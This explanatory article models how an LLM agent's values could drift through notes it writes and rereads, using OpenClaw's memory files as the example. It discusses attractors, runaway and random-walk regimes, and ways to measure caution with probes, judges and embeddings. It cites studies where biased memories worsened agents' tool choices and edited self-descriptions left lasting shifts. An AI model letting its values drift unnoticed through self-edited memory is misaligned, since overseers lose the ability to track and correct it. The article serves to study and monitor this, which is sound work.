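# Dynamical-systems models of value change in agents that read their own writing

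## What a self-written memory loop is

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, all the text it is given when it answers. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by sending messages or running programs. An agent that works for weeks needs some continuity, and a common solution is to let it keep notes in files and to load those notes into later prompts.

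In a self-written memory loop, an agent reads text that it wrote earlier, acts, and writes text that it will read later. Each version of the notes helps shape the next, so a small peculiarity in an early note may fade or grow with every round. In principle, an agent's values could change a great deal this way without anyone retraining the model. Dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule applies repeatedly, provides terms for describing where such a loop might end up.

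### One turn of the loop

OpenClaw, a software framework for running a personal assistant agent, is a convenient example because its memory consists of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model has no hidden state and remembers only what is saved to disk.

A pass through the loop begins when a session opens and the software puts several files into the prompt: standing instructions, a self-description, a profile of the user, a long-term memory file, and today's and yesterday's notes. The agent then does what the user asks, and it can search its older notes. It also writes as it works. The standing instructions, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, tell the agent to record decisions, opinions and lessons, and to document its mistakes so that later sessions don't repeat them. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the software inserts a silent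 extra turn that prompts the agent to save anything important before a summary replaces the older messages.

The last step in each pass through the loop is consolidation. *AGENTS.md* instructs the agent to read its recent daily notes every few days, add the useful parts to long-term memory and remove outdated entries. By default, a scheduled background process called "dreaming" now does most of this. It scores candidate entries and has a model choose which old entries to merge or replace. The next session starts with the changed files, which the model reads with the same frozen weights.

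Two details of the dreaming process affect how closed the loop is. The process promotes entries to long-term memory partly by how often earlier searches returned them, so the agent's past interests help decide which of its notes become permanent. It also promotes only material from the owner or the agent, not from untrusted sources. That is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but it probably raises the share of long-term memory that the agent wrote itself.

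Real loops also lose information. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that ran OpenClaw agents, found continuity between sessions fairly unreliable. If the long-term memory file exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but shortens the copy that goes into the prompt. For modelling purposes, the memory is therefore the text that reaches the model, which may be much less than the text on disk.

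### Four kinds of store

How an agent keeps notes determines how much of its past it can still use to correct itself. Four kinds of store cover most designs.

| Store | Example in OpenClaw | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running log | Daily notes | Every entry, as first written | The log grows, and old entries drop out of the prompt |
| Retrieved episodes | Older notes that a search brings back | The full collection on disk | The selection, with each new query |
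| Rewritten summary | Long-term memory file | Only what the last rewrite kept | Old wording, which the agent merges, replaces or deletes |
| Self-description | *SOUL.md* | Whatever the agent leaves alone | The agent's account of its own character, edited in place |

The same file name can refer to different kinds of store. In OpenClaw, *MEMORY.md* is the rewritten summary, but in the system from *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), it is a chronological log that grows after every exchange.

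*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) calls the two pure update rules "append" and "replace". Under "append", the loop adds each new text to the end of a growing transcript, as in a running log. Under "replace", the model next sees only the latest text, as when an agent fully rewrites a summary. Most working agents mix the two.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that the danger lies mainly in memory an agent can rewrite, because errors accumulate there, while an error in a fixed store affects only a single retrieval. This seems right when the fixed store is a library of documents that other people wrote. It is less clearly right for a log of the agent's own text, because an early entry can influence the next one even if nobody edits either. A log does, however, keep the original wording to check against.

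The self-description bears directly on the agent's character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, and includes a request that it inform the user of any change. By contrast, in the experiments of *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), no agent had permission to write to its own *SOUL.md*, as a precaution against personality drift.

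Locking or restoring one store does not lock or restore the others. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited an agent's self-description, let it accumulate memories under the edited version, and then put the original back. About two-thirds of the shift in behaviour remained. The test used five tasks and a single model family, so the figure deserves little weight, but it is plausible that the accumulated memories preserved part of the shift.

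### A rule that feeds on its own output

Picture a cook who keeps a recipe card for one soup. Every Sunday she reads the card, makes the soup, and writes a fresh card to replace the old one. Follow a single number, the grams of salt that the card calls for beyond what she would use if she had no card at all. Next Sunday's number depends on this Sunday's, plus some accident of handwriting or attention. In symbols,

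x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + noise,

where x(t) is the state at step t, F is the rule that turns one state into the next, and the noise is whatever chance adds. Mathematicians call F a map, and the loop consists of applying it again and again.

The outcome depends on how the cook responds to the card. Suppose the card lists 4 grams too much salt, and each time she moves the amount halfway back to her own taste. The excess runs 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and soon becomes smaller than the noise, so the loop settles. Zero excess is a fixed point, meaning the map sends it to itself, and an attractor, meaning the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. A cook who started 4 grams short would also end at zero. When any two starting points move closer at every step, as they do here, the map is a contraction.

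Now suppose that a card with a little extra salt gives her the idea that this is a salty soup, so she writes the next card with one and a half times the excess. An extra half a gram, too little to taste, grows to 0.75 grams, then 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5. Zero is still a fixed point, since a perfectly neutral card would produce another neutral card, but any small deviation from it now grows. The growth stops only when something else limits it, such as the most salt she is willing to write down. A cook who began half a gram short would keep reducing the salt until the recipe had none. The system then has two attractors, each with its own basin, the set of starting states that lead to it.

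In the last case she copies the card without tasting and makes a small slip each time, as often up as down. Nothing pulls the number back or drives it away, and the slips do not cancel exactly, so the recipe follows a random walk. After 100 Sundays it will typically be about ten slips' worth from where it began, in an unpredictable direction.

A loop can settle away from where it started. If the first cook halves the excess but also adds a gram each time, the card settles at a stable 2 grams above her taste. With noise, a settled loop keeps fluctuating within a band around its resting point, and over a few steps these fluctuations can look like wandering or the start of a runaway.

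For an agent, x is how far the notes lean from the model's base disposition, which is how the model behaves with an empty memory. F covers everything in one turn: reading, acting, reflecting and rewriting. Loops with this same structure can have three quite different long-run outcomes, as the equations later show.

### What counts as a change of value

Value change here means a lasting shift in what the agent chooses or endorses on a probe, a fixed set of questions or choices that never enters the agent's memory. An agent's notes change constantly, and most changes, such as recording a user's new address, have nothing to do with values. Even an agent that begins to write "caution is central to who I am" may not behave any more cautiously.

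The test must be fixed so that a change in the agent can be distinguished from a change in its circumstances. If an agent takes more risks in March than in January, the tasks may simply have become riskier. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* describes a procedure of this type, in which the system asks the agent a set of probe questions, condenses the answers into a code, counts the places where the code differs from a baseline, and raises a flag when the count passes a threshold. This procedure is meant to detect changes in identity, though, and the count alone does not show whether the agent made a different choice or only worded its answer differently, so a test of values has to score the choices.

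"Lasting" matters because a loop can change temporarily and then return to its old pattern. Kaplanski separates the runs in which an inserted text only altered the outcome from those in which the loop left its old pattern and had not returned by the end. The second group is considerably smaller.

The definition covers a shift whether or not it is bad, and whether it began with a value or a belief. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives the example of an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores that conclusion. Its trained concern for people would stay intact but apply to a different set of beings. This counts as value change here if the agent then keeps choosing differently on the same questions, even though someone could object that only a belief has changed.

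Direct evidence shows that notes can influence an agent's choices. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same task with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and checked whether the settings the models chose for their software tools got worse. Biased memories worsened the settings in every model tested, while neutral ones did little harm. The researchers supplied the memories, so the result covers the reading half of the loop but not what the agents would have written next.

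### Why the frozen weights matter

Because the weights never change, the base disposition stays the same however long the agent runs, which gives the loop a constant reference point and possibly a constant pull back towards it. If training has made a model firmly cautious, a note in favour of boldness may shift its behaviour only part of the way, and the lesson it then records will be less bold than the note it read. Tallam holds that trained dispositions often outweigh shallow self-edits today, but presents the general idea as a hypothesis about which layer of a system dominates at a given time.

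The same weights also write the notes, and they can do so with a consistent bias. A model might tend to turn "the user preferred to be asked this time" into "always ask first", because rules make tidier notes than incidents do. One such edit hardly matters, but the next session reads the rule, acts on it and summarises the result with the same bias. The weights don't change between sessions, so the bias persists. A single frozen model can therefore both cause drift in the notes and correct it. Which effect is stronger depends on the instructions and the kind of store as well as on the model.

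### Ancestry, and the limits of the analogy

The idea dates back at least to *Remembering* (1932), in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person reproduce a story or drawing from memory, then gave that version to the next person to reproduce, and so on. The versions grew simpler and drifted toward what the retellers already found familiar. Researchers on the evolution of language later studied similar chains, called iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output. An agent's memory is a chain of this kind in which the same agent does every retelling, so its quirks can't average out as they might across many people.

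*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) treats repeated paraphrasing as a dynamical system in which the text settles into a cycle with a fixed period. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, models an agentic loop as the repeated application of a map and sorts its behaviour into contractive, oscillatory and exploratory regimes. Both studies track the wording and meaning of text, so applying their terms to values needs separate evidence.

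Even for text, the vocabulary fits loosely. The theorems about attractors generally assume a known map on a smooth space, where changes can be arbitrarily small. Notes consist of words, which change in discrete steps, such as from "usually" to "always". Nobody can write down F for a language model with a prompt around it, and Tacheny says that one cannot verify the conditions that the classical stability theorems require. He therefore defines attractors operationally. He converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for stretches of the run in which those lists stay close together, and takes the centre of each stretch as an attractor. In his experiment, a model rewrote one sentence about music 50 times. The same run contained five attractors under a strict standard of closeness, two under a looser one, and one under the loosest.

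Proofs become possible if one gives up the defining features of a memory loop, sampled words and a growing context. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) held the prompt and input length fixed and fed a model a weighted average of its possible next words instead of an actual word. This produces a smooth, deterministic map, which Jones proved has attracting cycles for certain settings. He adds that ordinary text generation, which has both features, is a different system.

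Because sampling is random, two agents with identical starts and identical treatment can end up in different places. Kaplanski ran pairs of loops from the same prompt with no disturbance, and about 35% of the pairs finished in different groups of outcomes. This rate is called the stochastic floor. A claim that a loop "has two basins" must therefore rest on many runs and on a difference larger than chance alone produces.

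The last approximation is reducing a whole memory to the single number x. Two files can lean equally far toward caution, one because of a blunt rule at the top and the other because of forty small anecdotes, and the next rewrite may well change them differently. To the extent that it does, the current value of x does not determine later values, even on average.

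## Choosing the value to track and how to measure it

Applying the map to a real agent requires a procedure for measuring x. Suppose the agent is an assistant that handles a person's email and purchases, and the value of interest is caution, meaning whether it checks with the user before doing something hard to undo. Caution could be measured by the agent's choices in test situations, its answers to questions about its values, a score for the text of its notes, or the distance between its current text and an earlier version. These measurements can disagree badly. For most purposes, x should come from the agent's choices, and the other three are better as supporting evidence.

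### Choices on a fixed probe

A caution probe might consist of 40 short dilemmas in which the agent must either act at once or ask first, scored by the number of times it asks. A test that must run hundreds of times can't get much closer than this to measuring conduct. Tool settings can serve the same purpose. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* covered eight models and 105 scenarios, and found that the rate of worsened settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones.

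A probe tests a value only in the situations it includes. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine behavioural tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then retested the models on new scenarios that a generator wrote from a description of each test. The original results only weakly predicted which conditions would produce more of the behaviour in the new scenarios, with an average correlation of 0.14. A caution score from dilemmas about email and shopping may therefore reveal little about the same agent's caution with a company's software.

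The answer format can also distort the results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the values they favoured in concrete dilemmas. Letting models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, while still making them pick a side in the dilemmas, raised the rank correlation between the two from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one Llama model. Letting them also decline to choose in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because some of them declined nearly every time.

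In a memory loop, a forced choice can hide a shift from "ask first" to "it depends", while a free format may leave too few decisions to score. A reasonable compromise is to score the forced choices and run a second version with a "depends" option, only to count how often the agent chooses it. Neither format should change during the experiment.

### Answers to a values questionnaire

Questionnaires take little effort to run and cover many values at once. *ValueFlow* (2026) tests 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard instrument in psychology, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. Some questions are framed negatively, so an agent that always says yes does not score high on every value. A second model grades the answers from 0 to 10. The scores measure what the agent endorses when asked.

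The values a model endorses are a poor guide to how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a description of each test and asked how often they would show the behaviour. The answers correlated with the measured rates at only 0.04. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead raised the correlation to 0.16, which suggests that models answer from a general theory of AI assistants. Larger and newer models described themselves no more accurately, and models tended to understate their harmful behaviour.

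In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) put a persona into the prompt, which is closer to the case of an agent with a self-description file. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on the tendency to give way to a user's opinion (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Similarly, an agent whose notes call it careful could score higher on a caution questionnaire without consulting its user any more often.

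Notes can still change behavior, as the tool-setting results show. The difference may be that a stored preference for low cost applies directly to a setting, while the model has to work out what a broad trait like agreeableness implies. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating websites mentioned a value in their reasoning but then often chose the discounted or promoted item anyway.

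The questionnaire is still worth logging, because an agent that describes itself as careful may well put that description in its next note.

### The text of the notes, scored by a judge

A separate language model, the judge, can rate how cautious each saved version of the notes is. This can be done after the run, and it measures what the loop passes forward. It doesn't measure whether the notes affect the agent, and it is inaccurate if the judge reads the whole file on disk but the agent sees only a shortened copy.

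Model judges are also less reliable than their scores suggest. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had two people and two models rate the values expressed in the same 40 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.41 between the people and the better model, and 0.10 between the people and the other model. Even the better model agreed much more closely with one person (0.67) than with the other (0.35). A consistent bias in the judge matters less when tracking change in one agent, provided the same judge rates every version with the same instructions.

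### Distance between embeddings

Tacheny compared the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The method needs no questions or judge, and it will register changes that nobody thought to ask about.

Embeddings also reflect wording, sometimes more strongly than content. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) compared a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics with two rewrites. The rewrite with the opposite stance in nearly the same words scored 0.87 for similarity to the original, and the one with the same stance in new words scored 0.82. On 875 such sets, four common embedding models picked the statement with the matching opinion between 6% and 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

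Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, found the same weakness for facts. In 99.58% of cases, a small embedding model placed a near-copy with one altered fact closer to the original than a faithful rewrite. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and the model penalised length, which could also distort comparisons of notes that grow. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) acknowledges that simpler counts of shared words can flag harmless paraphrase as drift.

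A pilot by Tallam shows how this could produce a false alarm. On ten security tasks, editing an agent's self-description to favour directness moved one model's answers an average embedding distance of 0.153 from the control answers. The distance was still 0.149 after the original description was restored, with 50 generic technical notes left in memory that contained nothing about directness or caution. Tallam accepts that the pilot cannot separate a lasting change from the effect of adding any text to the prompt. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, which set the control's drift to zero, so part of the distance may be ordinary sampling variation.

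Distance from the start also has no sign, so it grows whether the notes become more cautious or more reckless. Blair and colleagues partly fix this by using people's votes on a topic to learn which directions in the embedding track opinion. This works well, but it requires the human judgements that the embedding was meant to avoid.

### Measuring on a copy

Asking an agent 40 questions about caution gives it 40 new experiences involving caution, which may end up in its notes. The experimenter should therefore question a fork, which is a complete copy of the agent, and discard it afterwards.

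1. Copy everything that the agent reads or that its software updates, including search indexes and usage counts. Because OpenClaw's dreaming process relies on those counts, a probe on the live agent could alter its later memory even if the agent wrote nothing.
2. Replace the copy's email, payment and other outside connections with dummies.
3. Put each dilemma to the copy in a fresh session, so that one answer cannot influence the next.
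4. Store the answers where the live agent cannot find them, and delete the copy.
5. Repeat the whole probe several times from the same saved state.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same setup to study memory failures over 50 to 200 sessions. At set checkpoints, the agent reads its memory without changing it and answers held-out questions, and a fixed rule scores the answers. In experiments that swap the underlying model partway through, a paired run without the swap serves as the control. Unlike these factual questions, questions about values have no answer key, so the reference point has to be the agent's own behaviour with an empty memory.

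Suppose that, over many runs with empty memory, the assistant asks first in 24 of the 40 dilemmas on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The base disposition is then 24, and

x = (score − 24) / 3.

A fork that asks first 30 times has x = +2. The probe measures how the notes affect choices, and this effect may be weaker than what the notes recommend. If the model acts on a constant fraction of the recommendation, every reading shrinks by the same factor, which cannot make a growing loop look like one that settles. It also helps to run the probe with neutral notes of similar length, to see how much the presence of text alone moves the score.

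The experimenter should fix the probing schedule in advance, for example every tenth session. If an agent revises its notes mostly after something goes wrong, probing it only at revisions would probably make it look more cautious than it usually is, and would miss changes that build up in a running log between revisions. The experimenter should still record how many rewrites fall between readings, because retention is measured per rewrite. Readings taken too far apart are nearly useless for estimating retention, because if 80% of a deviation survives each rewrite, only about 11% survives ten.

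### Noise that resembles a pull back to the mean

With this definition of x, a single run of the probe has a measurement error of about one unit. This error can make a loop with no tendency to return look strongly self-correcting.

Suppose many copies start with neutral notes and then follow a pure random walk, with each rewrite adding a random step with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 rewrites, the true states have a variance of 25 × 0.04 = 1. One run of the probe adds noise that also has a variance of 1. For copies that read +2, on average half of the reading is a real lean and half is noise, so their next reading averages about +1, although nothing has pulled their notes back. A line fitted to predict the next reading from the current one will have a slope of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A researcher may then conclude that each rewrite erases half of any deviation, when the true retention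 is 1.

Averaging several runs of the probe reduces the problem:

| Probe runs per reading | Variance of the noise | Apparent retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Two checks help when 25 runs are impractical. The first is to predict further ahead. Measurement noise lowers the slope by the same factor however far ahead the prediction is, so the random walk gives 0.5 at one, two and five rewrites ahead, whereas a loop that really halves its deviations at each rewrite gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.03. The second is to probe each saved state twice and correlate the two readings across copies. That correlation estimates the share of the variance that comes from real differences between copies, here 0.5, and dividing the apparent retention by it recovers the true value of 1.

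Blandfort and Pawar similarly estimate the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach for each measured behaviour given the noise, and they drop cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. A dilemma that the assistant always answers the same way adds nothing to a caution probe and is best replaced before the experiment starts.

### Whether one number is enough

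Forking allows a direct test of whether two equally cautious memories, such as the blunt rule and the forty anecdotes, change differently at the next rewrite. The experimenter prepares one of each with the same score and probes both many times to confirm that they match, since a single reading of +2 from each could easily come from different true states. The experimenter then makes many copies of each, gives them all the same next session, lets them rewrite their notes, and probes them again.

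If both groups average about the same, one number is enough for that kind of difference. If instead the copies with the rule average +1.8 and the copies with the anecdotes average +1.0, the score omits something that affects later change, and the state needs another dimension, perhaps the share of the lean that is stored in explicit rules. The comparison has to use averages because sampling alone makes identical copies diverge. With one probe run per copy and the noise levels above, about 26 copies of each memory would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8.

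Tallam's earlier experiment amounts to a version of this test, with the self-description file serving as the score. The control agent and the restored agent had the same file, but a judge rated the control's decisiveness at 2.0 and the restored agent's at 5.4. In Tallam's notation, an overseer sees only a projection of the agent's full state.

You can test whether the state is complete with one long run instead of copies, but only if measurement noise is small. The test is whether adding the previous reading improves a prediction that already uses the current one. If it does, the state may be incomplete, but noise produces the same result because two noisy readings locate the true state better than one.

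### Low individual drift in a changed population

The study by Atif and colleagues comes closest in this literature to measuring values over the long run in agents with memory, and its headline drift figures are low. They built about 1,200 simulated people from the World Values Survey, which has asked tens of thousands of respondents in dozens of countries about religion, work, family and politics. Ten of its questions place each person on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The simulated people then held 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the agent's memory, including the conversation's estimated effect on both axes.

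The questionnaire supplied only the starting profiles. To measure change, a judge read the transcripts and placed each agent on a five-point scale for each axis, once for its first two conversations and once for its whole history. Atif and colleagues used a strict count of drift, which includes moves from the original side to "balanced", and a lenient count, which excludes them.

| Model | Strict drift | Lenient drift | Traditional/survival group (10.3% at assignment) |
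|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% | 39.2% |

Few agents drifted, yet the group with traditional and survival values nearly doubled under one model and almost quadrupled under another. The group that was balanced on both axes shrank from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. These results can both be true because the drift count starts from the first two conversations, while the population figures start from the assigned profiles. By the end of those two conversations, more than half of the agents had already failed to express their assigned profile under the strict criterion.

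Several features of the design also favour low drift. The judge compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, and the agents averaged about six conversations each, so the first two made up roughly a third of that history. The judge gave both ratings in a single reply. The prompt restated the assigned values in every conversation and told the agents that values are "deeply ingrained". The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that is free to rewrite its own self-description.

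A low drift rate could hide a shift in the population even with a better baseline, because the rate doesn't measure the direction of change. If 40 agents in 1,000 change and all of them join a group of 103, that group grows by 39%. If the 40 scatter evenly, the overall distribution barely moves.

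## Writing the loop as a map: settling, runaway and wandering

One unit on the scale of the email assistant's caution now means asking first in three more of the 40 dilemmas. A model with four parameters is enough to show when the assistant's notes will settle, run away or wander. Its central assumption is that all responses are linear, which won't be exactly true of any real agent.

### One rewrite, line by line

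Suppose the notes lean x toward caution. The assistant follows them only in part, so its behaviour leans

w·x,

where w is the influence of the notes on behaviour. If w = 0.6, notes that recommend asking in 30 dilemmas instead of the usual 24 (x = 2) lead the assistant to ask in about 27.6, a lean of 1.2. A probe of the assistant's choices therefore reads w·x, which differs from x only in scale as long as w is constant.

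The assistant then writes about what it did. The new note leans

g·(w·x) + c + noise = G·x + c + noise.

The factor g measures how much a note exaggerates the session's lean. If g = 1.5, a session with a lean of 1.2 produces a note with a lean of 1.8, as can happen when the note turns an incident into a rule. The product G = w·g is the loop gain, the lean of a new note per unit of lean in the notes the assistant read. The writing bias c is the lean that the assistant's writing adds even when those notes were neutral. The noise, with standard deviation s, covers chance differences between sessions, including the user's requests and the model's sampling.

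The new text replaces only a fraction r of the memory, the rewrite share, so the state after the rewrite is

x' = (1 − r)·x + r·(G·x + c + noise).

Collecting the terms in x gives

x' = a·x + r·c + r·noise, with a = 1 − r(1 − G).

The number a is the retention, the fraction of a deviation that is still there after one rewrite.

The running example uses G = 0.9, r = 0.2, c = 0.05 and s = 0.5, so the retention is 0.98. These values are illustrative and were not measured in any agent. If x = 2, the assistant keeps four-fifths of its memory, which contributes 1.6 to the next state. The new fifth leans 1.85 on average and contributes 0.37, so the expected next state is 1.97.

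Two more assumptions in the model are that the replaced fifth leans as much as the rest of the memory and that the noise is independent from one rewrite to the next. The second fails if the user's requests come in runs, such as a month of holiday bookings.

### What determines the gain

The loop's behavior depends on w and g only through their product, G, and a modest change in either can move it across the boundary at G = 1. With g fixed at 1.5, an assistant that acts on 60% of the recommendations in its notes has a gain of 0.9. The gain is about 1 at 67% and 1.05 at 70%. An instruction to follow the notes more closely would raise w, and a template that calls for general lessons would probably raise g.

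The gain therefore depends on the instructions as much as on the model. Tacheny ran the same model under two prompts. When the prompt asked for a paraphrase of the previous text, the texts grew closer in meaning, and when it asked for a negation, their meaning kept changing and they formed no stable cluster. These results are about the meaning of short texts, not values.

The purpose of a note also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. A record of a mistake, which one would expect to lower the gain by making the mistake less likely, may instead make it more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools and found that, in all six, leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made the same call more likely. When the models always picked the most probable next word, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, against 0%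 before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call itself, and the error message made little difference. Models probably copy an exact command more readily than an attitude, so the result may not carry over to values. Still, a note reading "I sent the email without asking, which was a mistake" could conceivably push the assistant toward sending emails without asking.

### Settling, with the bias multiplied

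If G is between 0 and 1, the loop settles. At the fixed point the expected next state equals the current one, so x = a·x + r·c, which gives

x* = c/(1 − G).

In the running example, x* is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The writing bias alone is worth 0.15 of a dilemma out of 40, far too little to notice in any single note. The notes settle at ten times the bias because each generation of notes keeps 90% of the lean it inherited and adds another 0.05, and 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. The rewrite share drops out of the formula, so it affects how quickly the loop reaches the fixed point but not where the fixed point is.

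Any distance from the fixed point shrinks by the factor a at each rewrite, so the half-life is

ln(0.5)/ln(a),

or roughly 0.69/[r(1 − G)] when a is close to 1. With a = 0.98 it is about 34 rewrites. An assistant that consolidates its notes every night would take about five weeks to lose half of an unusual lean.

Noise keeps the loop moving after it has settled. For a chain that multiplies its state by a and then adds noise with a variance of 1, *Empirical processes of dependent random variables* gives a long-run variance of 1/(1 − a²). The noise entering the memory here has a standard deviation of r·s, so the variance is r²s²/(1 − a²). Substituting for a turns this into

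variance = r·s²/[(1 − G)(2 − r(1 − G))].

In the example, the variance is 0.05/0.198 ≈ 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. This is as large as the settled lean, so at any moment about one copy in six would have notes less cautious than the base disposition, even though the average copy is more cautious.

| Loop gain G | Bias multiplied by | Fixed point | Half-life in rewrites | Spread (standard deviation) |
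|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.50 | 34 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.00 | 69 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.00 | 346 | 1.58 |

Every quantity in the table grows as G approaches 1, and the fixed point grows faster than the spread. Predictions also become more sensitive to errors in G. If an experimenter knows G only to within 0.05, the predicted fixed point hardly changes at G = 0.5, but at G = 0.9 it could lie anywhere from 0.33 to 1.0.

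Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, come closest to fitting this model to data. At each turn of a conversation, they measured how far a model's probabilities for its next words diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the user's original goal and the same history. They then regressed the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current level. In the memory model, this regression has an intercept of r·c and a slope of −r(1 − G), so dividing the intercept by minus the slope gives the equilibrium, c/(1 − G). They estimated the equilibrium the same way. For one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when they inserted reminders of the user's goal.

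They conclude that drift levels off at a bounded value rather than running away. This may well be right for their conversations, but the regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because measurement noise alone can produce the negative slope, as with the caution probe. Their synthetic task also lasted only eight turns, and the divergence is unsigned and does not directly measure values.

### Gains of one and above, and over-correction

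At G = 1 the retention is 1, so nothing the assistant has written fades. The expected state rises by r·c at each rewrite (0.01 in the example), and the noise accumulates as a random walk with a typical size of r·s·√t after t rewrites (0.1·√t in the example). The walk's typical size exceeds the drift until the hundredth rewrite, when both equal 1.0.

Above 1, each rewrite enlarges the lean. Starting from neutral notes, the expected state is

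[c/(G − 1)]·(aᵗ − 1).

With G = 1.05 and the other parameters unchanged, a is 1.01 and the expected lean doubles about every 70 rewrites once it is large. The writing bias favours caution, but chance can push the notes below the point where the runaway changes direction, and about 8% of copies would eventually run away toward boldness.

A negative gain means that the assistant reacts against its notes. After reading several entries about checking with the user, it might decide that it is a nuisance and write that it should check less. A mild reaction only brings the loop back to its fixed point sooner. The state starts to overshoot and alternate when a falls below 0, that is, when G < 1 − 1/r, and the swings grow when a falls below −1, or G < 1 − 2/r. If the assistant replaces its whole memory each time (r = 1), these thresholds are 0 and −1. With r = 0.2, the four-fifths of the memory that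 stay in place damp the reaction, so the thresholds are −4 and −9, gains that seem implausible for any real agent.

The evidence on oscillation in text is mixed. If one number describes a loop that negates its previous text, the loop should alternate with a gain of about −1. Tacheny expected oscillation to be possible but saw none in either loop tested. The paraphrase loops in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* did cycle. There are many ways to negate a sentence, so a second negation need not lead back to the original, and a one-dimensional model can't represent that.

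### The first hundred rewrites

The formulas predict three very different long-run outcomes, but the differences take a long time to appear. The table shows the expected state and standard deviation across many copies that start with neutral notes and share r = 0.2, c = 0.05 and s = 0.5.

| Rewrites | G = 0.9 (settles) | G = 1 (wanders, with drift) | G = 1.05 (runs away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 ± 0.29 | 0.10 ± 0.32 | 0.10 ± 0.33 |
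| 25 | 0.20 ± 0.40 | 0.25 ± 0.50 | 0.28 ± 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.32 ± 0.47 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.64 ± 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.43 ± 0.50 | 1.00 ± 1.00 | 1.70 ± 1.77 |

The gain shrinks or enlarges an existing lean, so it has almost no effect near neutral, and all three loops begin by rising 0.01 per rewrite. After 25 rewrites, an experimenter comparing the averages of the settling and runaway loops would need more than 500 copies of each for an 80% chance of telling them apart, even with no measurement error. After 100 rewrites, about 17 copies of each would be enough.

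A single run is even less informative. After 100 rewrites, 16% to 19% of copies are below neutral in each of the three regimes. A developer who sees one assistant's caution rise by a few tenths over a month has learned almost nothing about whether it will stop rising. Estimating G well requires planting or disturbing notes.

### Saturation and two end states

A runaway cannot continue forever. The most cautious possible notes recommend asking in all 40 dilemmas, which is a lean of 5.3. With G = 1.05, the expected state would pass that limit after about 185 rewrites, so the response to the notes has to flatten before then.

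There is some evidence that the response to biased notes flattens early. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* varied the share of biased memories given to an agent from 0% to 100%, and found that even a small share could worsen the agent's tool settings almost as much as possible. If values behave the same way, the gain would be highest near neutral, where a small bias starts to grow, and low once the notes already lean a long way. However, tool settings may have less room to get worse than values do.

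The simplest saturating version of the model is

x' = tanh(G·x).

The function tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. Here x is the lean as a fraction of its maximum, the assistant rewrites its whole memory each time, and the writing bias and noise are both zero. Replacing only part of the memory each time would slow the approach to the fixed points without moving them.

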